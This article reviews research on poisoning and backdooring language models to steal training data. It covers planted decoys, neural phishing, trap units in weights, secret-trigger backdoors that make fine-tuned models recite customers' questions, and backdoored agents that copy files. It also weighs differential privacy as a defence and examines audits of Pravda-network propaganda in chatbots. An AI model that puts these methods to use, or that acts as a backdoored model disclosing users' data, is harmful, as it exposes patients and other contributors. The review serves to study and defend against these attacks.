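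Tramèr and colleagues also studied a case where two parties, such as two hospitals, train a model on their combined records. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, lets them do this without showing each other their data, but it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals about the records. One party can still poison the model by mislabeling its own half of the data. With the poisoning, an attack that correctly identified half of the other party's records also wrongly flagged 3% of records that weren't used in training, compared with 24% without it.

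### Guessing a six-digit number

The training text for a language model has no labels to falsify, so the attacker gives the text a false continuation instead. Tramèr's team trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 3 million tokens from Wikipedia. They inserted a 125-token passage followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the passage but not the number, and could see the probability the model assigned to each of the million possible numbers.

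Ranking the numbers by probability alone didn't work well, because language models assign high probabilities to numbers like 123456 whatever the secret is. The researchers corrected for this by training shadow models on similar text without the secret. A number is a good guess if the target model gives it an unusually high probability and the shadow models don't.

They then poisoned the training data by repeating the known passage 64 times with the same meaningless ending. The model learned to predict that ending with high confidence, so the single true continuation had more influence on the model. In the strongest version, the attacker also chose the text before the secret, using something unusual for Wikipedia, such as computer code. Someone who designs a form that patients fill in might have that much control.

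| What the attacker could do | Average exposure | Equivalent rank out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model only | 3.1 bits | 117,000 |
| Poison the data and choose the passage | 7.3 bits | 6,300 |
| Train shadow models | 7.4 bits | 5,900 |
| Train shadow models and poison the data | 9.2 bits | 1,700 |
| Train shadow models, poison the data and choose the passage | 11.4 bits | 370 |

The last column converts the average exposure back into a rank, so it doesn't match the medians of 9,018 and 230 exactly. Poisoning helped about as much as shadow models did, which matters because an attacker may not be able to afford to train even one shadow model of a large commercial system.

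In the strongest version, the attacker found 42% of the secrets within 100 guesses, compared with 10% for an attacker who used only shadow models. But guesses are useful only if the attacker can check them. If the clinic's website locks an account after ten wrong record numbers, 230 guesses are still too many. The attacker also had to know at least eight tokens of the text before the secret, and many chatbots don't show the probabilities that this attack requires.

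### Surrounding a secret with decoys

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) described an attack that can make a model write out the secret itself. The attacker contributes decoys, which are records in the same format as the victim's but with random values in place of the secret. The poison is meant to raise the model's loss on the decoys, while ordinary training on the victim's record lowers the loss on the true value. The true value then becomes a point of low loss surrounded by values to which the model assigns very low probability.

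In the most direct version, the attacker changes what the training procedure minimises:

total loss = (sum of losses on genuine records) − α × (sum of losses on decoys)

The number α sets the strength of the attack. Because of the minus sign, training makes the genuine records more probable and the decoys less probable. To do both, the model has to store the victim's particular number, because the decoys also contain nine-digit numbers and learning the format alone wouldn't distinguish them from the genuine records.

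Changing the training procedure is model poisoning, and someone who only contributes data can't do it. For an attacker who can only contribute data, the researchers used another model to adjust the decoys so that ordinary training on them would push the weights in roughly the same direction as the minus sign would have.

They tested this data-only version with 100 secrets on nine language models, which had between 82 million and 13 billion weights. They counted how many of the secrets each model would produce with more than a certain probability when given the text in front of them:

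| Probability of the secret | Without poison | With poisoned data | Average across models with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 0–15% of secrets | 92–100% | 98% |
| Above 0.3 | Not reported | 68–100% | 86% |
| Above 0.5 | 0–1% | 54–100% | 75% |

Al Mamun and colleagues give an extraction rate of 86% for language models, which matches the middle row's average. A secret with a 0.5 probability of appearing in each attempt appears at least once in two attempts 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²), so an attacker would need very few queries.

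The attack also worked on models that read images. The researchers fine-tuned three such models on pictures that included made-up medical forms, each with a patient's Social Security, credit card or phone number. When they showed a poisoned model the rest of a form and asked for the missing number, it gave the correct number a probability above 0.5 for 83–90% of the targets.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker has to know the record's format and the words that come before the secret, which at the clinic would include the patient's name and how the files present it. The attacker also needs a surrogate model with the same architecture as the clinic's. The architecture may be easy to guess if the clinic uses a popular open model.

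The number of decoys matters too. With one secret and GPT-2 Small, 100 decoys raised the secret's probability from about 0.003 to 0.44, but 50 raised it only to 0.09, and 500 or 1,000 worked less well than 100. The attacker can't try different numbers on the clinic's own model. A hundred decoys would be only 0.5% of the clinic's 20,000 examples, but the language models in these experiments went through their training data 20 times, which gives a model many chances to memorise a record. The clinic might go through its files only two or three times.

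The paper formally defines decoys as values close to the secret, but an attacker couldn't choose such values without knowing the secret. The worked example doesn't have this problem because it uses random numbers.

### Asking for other people's questions by topic

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) removed most of these assumptions. The attacker knows what subject the training data covers but not how any record is worded, and sees only the text that the finished model writes. But the attacker can't choose a victim, and instead tries to recover as many of the other contributors' questions as possible.

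In ordinary fine-tuning data, a user asks a question and an assistant answers it. An attacker contributes some examples of this kind, along with others in which the user requests a question about a topic, such as quadratic equations, and the assistant writes one. The second kind teaches the model to write questions when someone names a topic. The attacker supplies only their own questions, but the model has also trained on other people's and starts to reproduce some of them.

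Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models on 5,040 genuine examples from each of two public datasets, one of mathematics questions and one of mathematics and coding questions. They then repeated the training with 50 poisoned examples added, about 1% of the total. The table gives the share of genuine questions that each model reproduced almost word for word:

| Model | Mathematics, clean → poisoned | Mathematics and coding, clean → poisoned |
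|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 1.84% → 4.55% | 1.19% → 0.84% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.31% → 2.79% | 1.90% → 5.85% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 1.85% → 3.15% | 1.21% → 5.97% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.38% → 8.84% | 1.84% → 2.28% |

In the worst case for the contributors, the rise from 2.38% to 8.84% is from roughly 120 questions to 450. But the results varied a lot, and the smallest model leaked less on one dataset after poisoning. In a further test on general and finance questions, both Qwen models also leaked less after training with 100 poisoned examples than their clean versions did.

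The amount of genuine data made little difference. With 100 poisoned examples, extraction from the smallest model stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the mathematics dataset grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000. Similarly, Souly and colleagues needed a near-constant number of documents to plant a backdoor. Making ten times as many queries helped the attacker much more, raising the smallest model's extraction rate from 6.5% to 19.3%.

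Automatic filters mostly missed the poison, because it consists of ordinary, well-written questions. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with the 5,040 genuine ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags:

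F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.369 × 0.388 ÷ (0.369 + 0.388) ≈ 0.378

That detector missed about 61% of the poisoned examples, and most of the examples it flagged were genuine.

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained the models to predict both the questions and the answers. Training them to predict only the answers worked better than the filters. The models then reproduced fewer questions word for word, and poisoning made only a small difference, though poisoning still made them more likely to reveal what a question had been about.

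This attack would be harder to carry out at the clinic, because the attacker writes only the patient's side of each conversation. A nurse is unlikely to reply to a request for a sample question from another patient, but a chatbot might. In a version of the experiment where a chatbot wrote all the replies, 100 poisoned examples raised the largest model's extraction rate on the mathematics questions from 2.38% to 3.49%, compared with 8.44% when the attacker wrote both sides.

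The attacker would also have trouble using the results. Each test produced tens of thousands of questions, but only a few hundred closely matched real ones. Without the training data, the attacker can't easily tell a real patient's message from a plausible invented one. None of the extracted questions contained medical records, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would reproduce those.

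### Differential privacy

These attacks all depend on one person's record having a noticeable effect on the trained model. Differential privacy limits that effect. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models:

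P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ allows a small chance that the limit fails. If both were zero, the extra record would have no effect on the model.

The guarantee still holds when the other records are poisoned, because the definition covers every pair of training sets that differ by one record. Let *D*′ contain the other patients' messages and all the attacker's poison, and let *D* contain the same data plus one patient's record. The inequality applies to this pair whatever poison the attacker chooses. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) explains that the guarantee also covers anything someone later calculates from the model, whatever the method.

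The usual way to achieve this is a modified training procedure called DP-SGD. At each step, it calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set limit, and adds random noise to the total. Tramèr's attack works by giving one record an unusually large influence, which this limit prevents. However, the noise makes the model less accurate.

A given budget protects some facts much better than others. Suppose that δ is zero and that, without the patient's record, an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing their six-digit number. With the record in the training data, that chance can be at most e^ε in a million. For membership, suppose the attacker starts out 50% sure that the record was there. After seeing the model, they can be at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) sure:

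| Privacy budget ε | Highest chance of guessing a six-digit number at once | Highest certainty that the record was there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 95% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may be much less successful. But the limits illustrate a conclusion that Stock and colleagues reach with a more precise method. Training with a large privacy budget may not stop someone from finding out whether a known record was in the training data, but it can still stop them from reconstructing a long and unusual secret.

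The clinic would also have to decide what counts as one record. If it counts each message as a record, a patient who wrote 30 messages has a combined budget 30 times as large. Choices like this make vendors' claims hard to compare, and NIST has published guidelines for evaluating them.

### Did the decoy attack get past this defence?

Al Mamun and colleagues found that DP-SGD stopped their poisoned model from writing out the secret. But when they compared the model's losses on many candidate numbers, the true number could still stand out in a model that remained accurate. They conclude that differential privacy as commonly used doesn't protect against the attack.

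That would be surprising, because comparing losses is just another calculation on the finished model, which the guarantee covers. The privacy budgets in their results explain most of the apparent conflict:

| Privacy budget ε | Model's loss on new text | Position of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | In the top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | In the top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | In the top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | In the top 5 |
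| Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | First |

In the three rows with an infinite budget, the researchers added different amounts of noise, but never enough to give any guarantee. The true number came first only in two of these rows. A budget of 500 is finite, but its guarantee has no practical value because e^500 has 218 digits.

Only the first row has a budget near the range used in practice, and the evidence of a leak there is weak. The true number scored slightly below the average candidate, so it probably made the top 100 only because the list was short. The test also used one secret and one small model, and the attacker controlled the training procedure as well as the data.

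The researchers are right that their private models were of little use. A loss of 4.81 corresponds to a perplexity of about 123, compared with about 2 for the model in the last row. But Stock and colleagues cite earlier work that fine-tuned language models of 50 to 300 million weights to competitive accuracy with budgets of 3 and 8. The poor accuracy may therefore come partly from how Al Mamun's team set up the training. Nobody has yet shown this leak in an accurate model trained with a budget in that range. The results support only a narrower warning that adding a little noise to training, without checking the budget, may stop a model from writing out a secret but still leave it open to other attacks.

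### Membership tests that give the wrong answer

Poison can also make membership tests less reliable, which matters because attackers aren't the only people who use them. An author might use one to argue that a company trained a model on her novel, or a former patient to argue that the clinic trained one on his messages. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can plant training data can reverse the results.

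The word "member" is ambiguous. If the training data contains a close paraphrase of a patient's message, a test may flag the message even though it isn't in the data. Some researchers therefore count a text as a member if anything sufficiently similar was in the training data. Mangaokar and colleagues tried four definitions of "sufficiently similar" and attacked each near the cutoff between texts that qualify and texts that don't.

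To produce a false positive, the researchers planted texts that fell just outside the definition of a match but affected the model in much the same way as the target text would have. To produce a false negative, they replaced a matching text with an altered version that still met the definition but that the test did not detect.

They fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model on 100,000 background texts and 500 test records, and measured each test by its AUC. This is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random member than to a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The most accurate test gave these results on a dataset of personal information:

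| What counts as a match | AUC without poison | AUC with poison |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | 0.625 | 0.022 |
| Seven tokens in a row in common | 0.647 | 0.089 |
| Similar meaning | 0.632 | 0.281 |
| Few edits between the texts | 0.642 | 0.337 |

An AUC of 0.089 means the test nearly always ranked the two the wrong way round. Tests that examine a whole collection of texts also failed. With the seven-token definition, the *p*-value for texts that were in the training data rose from 0.007 to 0.999, which turns strong evidence of membership into none. For texts that weren't in the data, it fell from 0.952 to less than 0.001.

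Making the test more accurate doesn't solve the problem. Mangaokar and colleagues proved that a test's advantage over guessing on clean data and its advantage on poisoned data can't add up to more than the attacker's error in imitating the target's effect. If the attacker can imitate that effect almost perfectly, any advantage on clean data comes with a roughly equal or larger disadvantage on poisoned data. In their experiments, the test that performed best on clean data often performed worst on poisoned data.

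Causing a false positive took ten planted texts per target, which an outsider could supply. Causing a false negative took only one, but the attacker had to replace the matching text, which someone who can only add messages to the clinic's files can't do. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and even without poison the tests were only moderately better than chance.

It is also debatable whether a false positive under the exact-text definition is really false. If somebody plants a near-copy of a patient's message in the training data, the model has learned what the message contained, and the test is wrong only about whether the original was included. The patient has still lost some privacy, but the clinic may not be to blame.

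Tramèr's attackers could rely on their membership tests because they knew exactly what poison they had planted and could include it in their shadow models. A judge or an auditor doesn't know what was planted, so they would need to examine the training files and contributor records to find out whether the clinic used a patient's messages.

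## Can poison planted early steal data that is added later?

An attacker can also poison a model before the clinic fine-tunes it on patients' messages. An outsider might plant text in the developer's pretraining data, or a supplier could tamper with the model before releasing it. The clinic's own files would contain no poison, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

### Teaching a model to memorise a kind of secret

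*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack called neural phishing. The attacker first plants short, harmless-looking texts in the early training data, such as a biography that ends with a made-up identity number. An organisation later fine-tunes the model on private data, in which a real person's number follows a similar description. The attacker then prompts the fine-tuned model with that description, and the model continues with the real number.

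The planted texts don't contain the secret, but the researchers believe they teach the model to memorise that kind of information. After dozens of examples, the model seems to memorise the next number of the same kind more readily, even when that number appears only once or twice.

Most of the experiments used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, fine-tuned on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The researchers added a 12-digit secret to the emails twice and counted a success only if the model produced all 12 digits. They repeated each test at least 100 times with new secrets. Without poison, the attack never worked. With poison, the success rate depended on how much the attacker knew about the text before the secret:

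| Planted texts | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| 50 random sentences unrelated to the secret | 10% |
| Biographies of Alexander Hamilton, when the secret followed a different person's biography | Up to 40% |
| 25 texts with the same wording as the text before the secret | About 67% |

The attacker didn't need the exact wording to extract the secret. Prompts that changed details such as the person's name, age and employer worked better than the original text. Larger models leaked more, and secrets that appeared twice were recovered about 20 percentage points more often than those that appeared once. Removing duplicates from the training data didn't stop the attack, because the attacker could make every planted text different.

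### Poison planted during pretraining

In most of these tests, the researchers added the poison after pretraining, shortly before the secret. Only one experiment tested whether the effect lasts when the poison comes earlier. The researchers took a copy of the model from about a third of the way through pretraining, trained it on 50 poisoned texts, and then trained it on clean Wikipedia text for 10,000 steps. When they then added the secret, the attack still recovered it about 30% of the time. For a model that had finished pretraining before it saw the poison, the rate was almost 10%.

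This is the main evidence that an outsider could use the attack, but the test conditions favored the attacker. According to the paper's appendix, the poisoned texts had the same wording as the text before the secret. Panda and colleagues didn't test whether a stranger's biography would work that early. They also put one poisoned text into each of 50 training steps, alongside about 63 clean ones, whereas poison from the web would be scattered through a far larger dataset. The model also had no post-training before it was trained on the secret.

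If 50 texts were enough, planting them would take fairly little effort. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% chance of inclusion for web comments. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 37,000 pages, of which about 1,300 would have comment sections.

The success rates above also assume that the attacker can query the model as soon as it has trained on the secret. In practice, the attacker has to wait until training ends, and further training may have erased the secret by then. In one test, the attack still worked well after 400 further steps of clean training but not at all after 1,000. This erasure would do little to protect the clinic's patients. With 64 examples per step, one pass through the clinic's 20,000 examples takes about 313 steps, so every record would appear within the last 313 steps of training.

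### Weights that capture training examples

Two papers from 2024 have the title *Privacy Backdoors* but describe different attacks. In the first, Feng and Tramèr (2024) edited a model's weights so that fine-tuning would store some of the customer's training examples in those weights. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, because the attacker adds no training data.

The attack uses single units of the network as traps. A unit takes a list of numbers *x*, which represents the input, and calculates:

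*h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

The attacker chooses the weights *w* and the bias *b* so that *h* is above zero for very few inputs. When one of the customer's examples activates the unit, the next training step changes *w* by −*ηgx* and *b* by −*ηg*, where *η* is the learning rate and *g* is the rate at which the loss changes with *h*. Dividing the first change by the second gives *x*, the training example.

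Suppose the example consists of the numbers 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and *ηg* is 10. The three weights change by −2, −7 and −5, and the bias changes by −10. The attacker set the original values, so they can calculate these changes from the fine-tuned model. Dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives back 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5.

Later examples would corrupt this record if they activated the same unit. The attacker therefore makes *g* large and positive, so that the same training step pushes *h* below the threshold and no later input activates the unit. This works if the model misclassifies the captured example. With *C* categories, the probability of this is about 1 − 1 ÷ *C*, or 98% for 50 categories.

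Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from an image classifier and from a version of BERT that sorted questions by type. They recovered some of the questions almost perfectly, but didn't test the attack on a chatbot. After fine-tuning, the tampered image model was 82.6% accurate, compared with 95.0% for the original, and a customer might notice the difference. To get the examples out of models like these, the attacker also has to read the fine-tuned weights, which the clinic has no reason to publish. A version of the attack that needed only queries worked on a much smaller network.

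A simpler trap lets an attacker find out whether one chosen example was in the fine-tuning data just by querying the model. The researchers used it to test differential privacy on small image models. The guarantee held, but the attacker learned nearly as much as it allows. Some developers choose a privacy budget above 8 because they assume that real attacks fall well short of the theoretical limit. Such a budget gives little protection against membership inference if the model they fine-tune came from an untrustworthy source.

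### Preparing a model for membership inference

The other paper, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to make membership inference easier. The attacker already has copies of certain records and wants to know which of them a customer will use for fine-tuning. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to memorise all of them. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of the records in the customer's data, while its memory of the others fades. The attacker can tell the two groups apart by the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to each record.

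For image models, the researchers instead made the model unusually bad at predicting the target records. Fine-tuning then improved its predictions much more for target records that were in the customer's data than for those that weren't.

They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of the records that weren't in the fine-tuning data. At that setting, it correctly identified these shares of the records that were:

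| Records | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names and contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Personal details from a public dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Hospital records | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 stolen medical notes, and the clinic fine-tuned its model on 50 of them. At the rates in the last row, the attacker would identify about 47 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 950. With a clean model, the attacker would identify about 1 of the 50, with the same number of false alarms.

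The attacker must already have a record to use this attack, so it doesn't reveal what the record says. The attacker also needs to see the model's probabilities, not just its text. A customer would have little reason to suspect poisoning, because after fine-tuning the poisoned language models predicted ordinary text at least as well as clean ones. However, the main language tests used a small model with 125 million weights and repeated each private record ten times in the fine-tuning data.

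### Recovering a customer's questions

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a more direct theft that needs only the text the model produces. (This isn't the Zhang whose team studied pretraining.) Before releasing a model, its creator trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user's question from its training data. The instruction specifies the question's first word, so the creator can target questions that start with that word. A customer then fine-tunes the model on private data and puts it online. When the creator sends the instruction, the model writes out the customer's questions instead of the ones it learned to repeat before release.

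The attack relies on a common default in fine-tuning software, which trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers. The model therefore learns what the customer's questions look like, but it normally doesn't write them when answering a user. The backdoor makes it write them when it receives the secret instruction. At the clinic, the questions would be patients' messages.

The researchers tried this on four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning them on 5,000 examples of general or financial questions. When the attacker had to guess the questions' first words from public datasets, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew all the first words and how many questions began with each.

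These rates required a very large number of queries. The practical attack tried 50 to 300 first words and collected 2,000 answers for each one that seemed genuine, for a total of up to 600,000. The best case took 200 answers for each of the 5,000 questions, or a million in total. A small clinic might notice that much traffic. The attacker would also have to separate real questions from invented ones, although real ones tend to come up more often.

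The figures also depend on the rest of the set-up. Furukawa and Oprea compared this attack with their own, in which the attacker only contributes examples, and theirs recovered more. Yet their best result with 50 poisoned examples was 8.84%. This isn't directly comparable with the 76.3%, because they used different data, collected only about 40,000 answers and trained for three passes instead of five.

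### What stopped the theft

Zhang and colleagues tested several ways to stop the attack. Some of the results below are given as overlap, which is how much text each answer shares with the closest real question, counting from the first word.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking for training questions in different words, to expose the backdoor | Worked for a backdoor with a natural instruction, but not for one with a nonsense phrase |
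| Fine-tuning for more passes | Increased the leak |
| Adding 1,000 safety examples | Made little difference |
| Fine-tuning with differential privacy | Cut the average overlap from 50.9% to about 1%, but cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6% |
| Training only on the answers | Cut the average overlap from 29.8% to 5.2% |

The first test shows that an attacker can easily avoid detection by using a nonsense phrase as the trigger. When the trigger was a natural instruction, a reworded version of it still recovered 26.7% of the questions from the backdoored model, compared with 4.6% from a clean model, a difference a customer could spot. When the trigger was a nonsense phrase, the same reworded request recovered only 6.2%, which would look normal.

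Differential privacy stopped the model from writing out private text even with a privacy budget of 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. A little noise was enough, as it was against the decoy attack. The loss of accuracy was severe, but it was measured on only one model and one task.

Training only on the answers looks like the most practical option for the clinic. It left an overlap of 5.2%, compared with 13.4% for a model with no backdoor that had also trained on the questions. But it doesn't protect private details in the answers, and a nurse's reply may well repeat a patient's symptoms or test results.

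A customer can also become a victim by merging models, which means combining their weights into one model. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a model that an attacker has trained to reveal personal information on request. If someone merges it with a model trained on private data, the merged model may also reveal personal information on request.

### Agents with access to private files

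A backdoored agent could steal data that was never in any training set. Zhang and Pei (2026) study backdoored agents that disclose stored user data. Because such data isn't in the model's weights, neither differential privacy nor training only on the answers would protect it.

The pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted could lead to the same kind of theft, because it makes an agent run a program that could copy any files the agent can open. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again. The researchers measured only how often the agent produced the command, so their results don't show how much data an attacker could take.

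### Who could carry out these attacks?

| Attack | What the attacker poisons | Access needed later | What leaks | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and colleagues | Training text | The model's answers | A number such as a bank account number | 10–67% of secrets with late poison; about 10–30% with early poison and known wording |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining text | None, if the trigger occurs naturally | Potentially any file the agent can open | Not measured; the largest model produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts |
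| Feng and Tramèr | The model's weights | The fine-tuned weights | Whole training examples | Dozens |
| Wen and colleagues | The model, through extra training | The model's probabilities and copies of the records | Whether a record was in the data | 87–96% of records in language models, with 1% false positives |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model, through extra training | The model's answers, in very large numbers | Users' questions | Up to 76.3%, or 94.9% at best |

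An outsider who can only publish text could attempt neural phishing or the agent backdoor. The evidence is stronger for the agent backdoor because it survived full post-training, but its best results required about 500,000 documents. Neural phishing might need far fewer, but none of these studies tested it with scattered poison, little knowledge of the secret and realistic post-training all at once. An outsider could plausibly use neural phishing to steal the patient's record number, but this has not been proven.

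The attacks by Feng and Tramèr, Wen's team and Zhexin Zhang's team need a malicious supplier, who could be the model's original developer or anyone who persuades the clinic to download a tampered copy of a popular model. Wen's attack on language models consists of training on the target records, so an outsider might be able to imitate it by publishing those records where a scraper would collect them. The researchers didn't test this, and the effect would have to survive the rest of pretraining.

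Furukawa and Oprea point out that customers can reduce the risk from malicious suppliers by getting models directly from trusted sources. This doesn't help against poisoned pretraining data, because the trusted developer may not know that its model is affected.

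## Has anyone poisoned a model outside the laboratory?

People have tried to poison AI models through the open web, and some propaganda has reached the archives that developers use to train models. But no one has shown that material planted in any of the main campaigns of 2024 to 2026 changed what a commercial model learned.

Confirming that someone has poisoned a model outside the laboratory requires evidence that they deliberately tried, that their material got into the model's training data, and that it changed the trained model's behavior. News reports usually establish the attempt and then quote a false answer from a chatbot. That answer doesn't prove that the material was in the training data or changed the model, because the chatbot may have found the planted page through a web search while answering.

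### Training or search?

Suppose a chatbot with web access repeats a false claim that someone planted online. Several checks can help to separate the two explanations:

| Check | Points to search | Points to training | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn search off and ask again | The claim disappears | The claim remains | The model may just be agreeing with a claim in the question |
| Compare the dates | The claim is newer than the training data | The claim is older | Search can find old claims too |
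| Block the planted page | The claim disappears | The claim remains | Other pages may repeat it |
| Read the citations | The answer links to the planted page | The answer has no source | Some searches leave no citation |

The last weakness affected the Global Disinformation Index study *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

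A false answer that comes from a model's training may still have nothing to do with the attack. Checking this requires comparing the model with a copy trained without the planted material. Only the developer of a commercial model can do that, so outsiders can rarely show that the planted material caused the answer.

### What chatbots repeat from the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to these sites in Wikipedia articles, notes on X and chatbots' answers (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025).

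Some evidence suggests that Russian propagandists want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a plan by the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency to influence AI by creating thousands of fake websites and Wikipedia clones. Neither Dougan's claim nor the agency's plan is evidence of success, and propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their influence, such as justifying their budgets.

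Dougan's remark comes from Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which reports an audit by the company NewsGuard. According to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The Russia-focused publication Ridl puts the total at 450 answers, which works out at three per story for each chatbot. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* gives the results as percentages, from which the counts follow:

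| Response | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false story | 33.55% | 151 |
| Gave no answer | 18.22% | 82 |
| Debunked the story | 48.22% | 217 |

Ridl adds that 56 of the 450 answers, or 12%, linked directly to Pravda sites. A link suggests that the chatbot found the page by searching. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves write that the network is infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although heise online's headline is about training data.

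They also state that chatbots' outputs now incorporate 3.6 million Pravda articles from 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) traces the number to the American Sunlight Project, a research group that had counted the articles the network published, not the articles any chatbot used.

### Gaps in the news

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputed both NewsGuard's figure and its explanation. "LLM grooming" is the American Sunlight Project's term for flooding the web with material to influence language models. A data void is a subject that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search brings up whatever else there is.

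A paper in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. It also objected that NewsGuard had counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked everything from both Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city:

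4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 sessions × 13 questions = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four did both. Almost all of the answers citing Pravda sites were responses to the narrow questions. The researchers take this as evidence for data voids, arguing that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of question.

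Their evidence that chatbots found these pages by searching is good, but the last step of the argument is weak. Poisoned training data should also have the most effect on obscure subjects, where it competes with few accurate pages, so trouble with narrow questions fits both explanations. Citations also can't explain the 17 answers that supported a false claim without linking to Pravda. Those might reflect other websites, something the model had learned, or a tendency to agree with the question.

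### The audits of 2026

Later audits asked more questions and got very different figures. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest. Greene and Shapiro's software wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about propaganda themes agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions. Models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but they cited reliable news far more often.

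*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. When the question was in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

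Exposure to these sources didn't rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign. Data voids can't explain the pattern either, because the sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects.

GDI deliberately looked for data voids, asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention. About 70% of each model's answers repeated the claim, though often with an attribution or a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers on such claims.

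One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Mistral was asked this eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Russian state media had reported the capture on 19 July 2026, and one of Mistral's answers described the situation "as of August 2026". The report had very little time to enter the training data, so search is a much more likely source.

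The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) also found that a question's phrasing affected how often Kremlin-attributed sources came up. They appeared for almost a quarter of its queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views, compared with just over 10% of neutral ones.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false Pravda stories | Repeating the story | 33% |
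| Alyukov and colleagues | Known false claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes | Agreeing with Kremlin narratives | Under 10% |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
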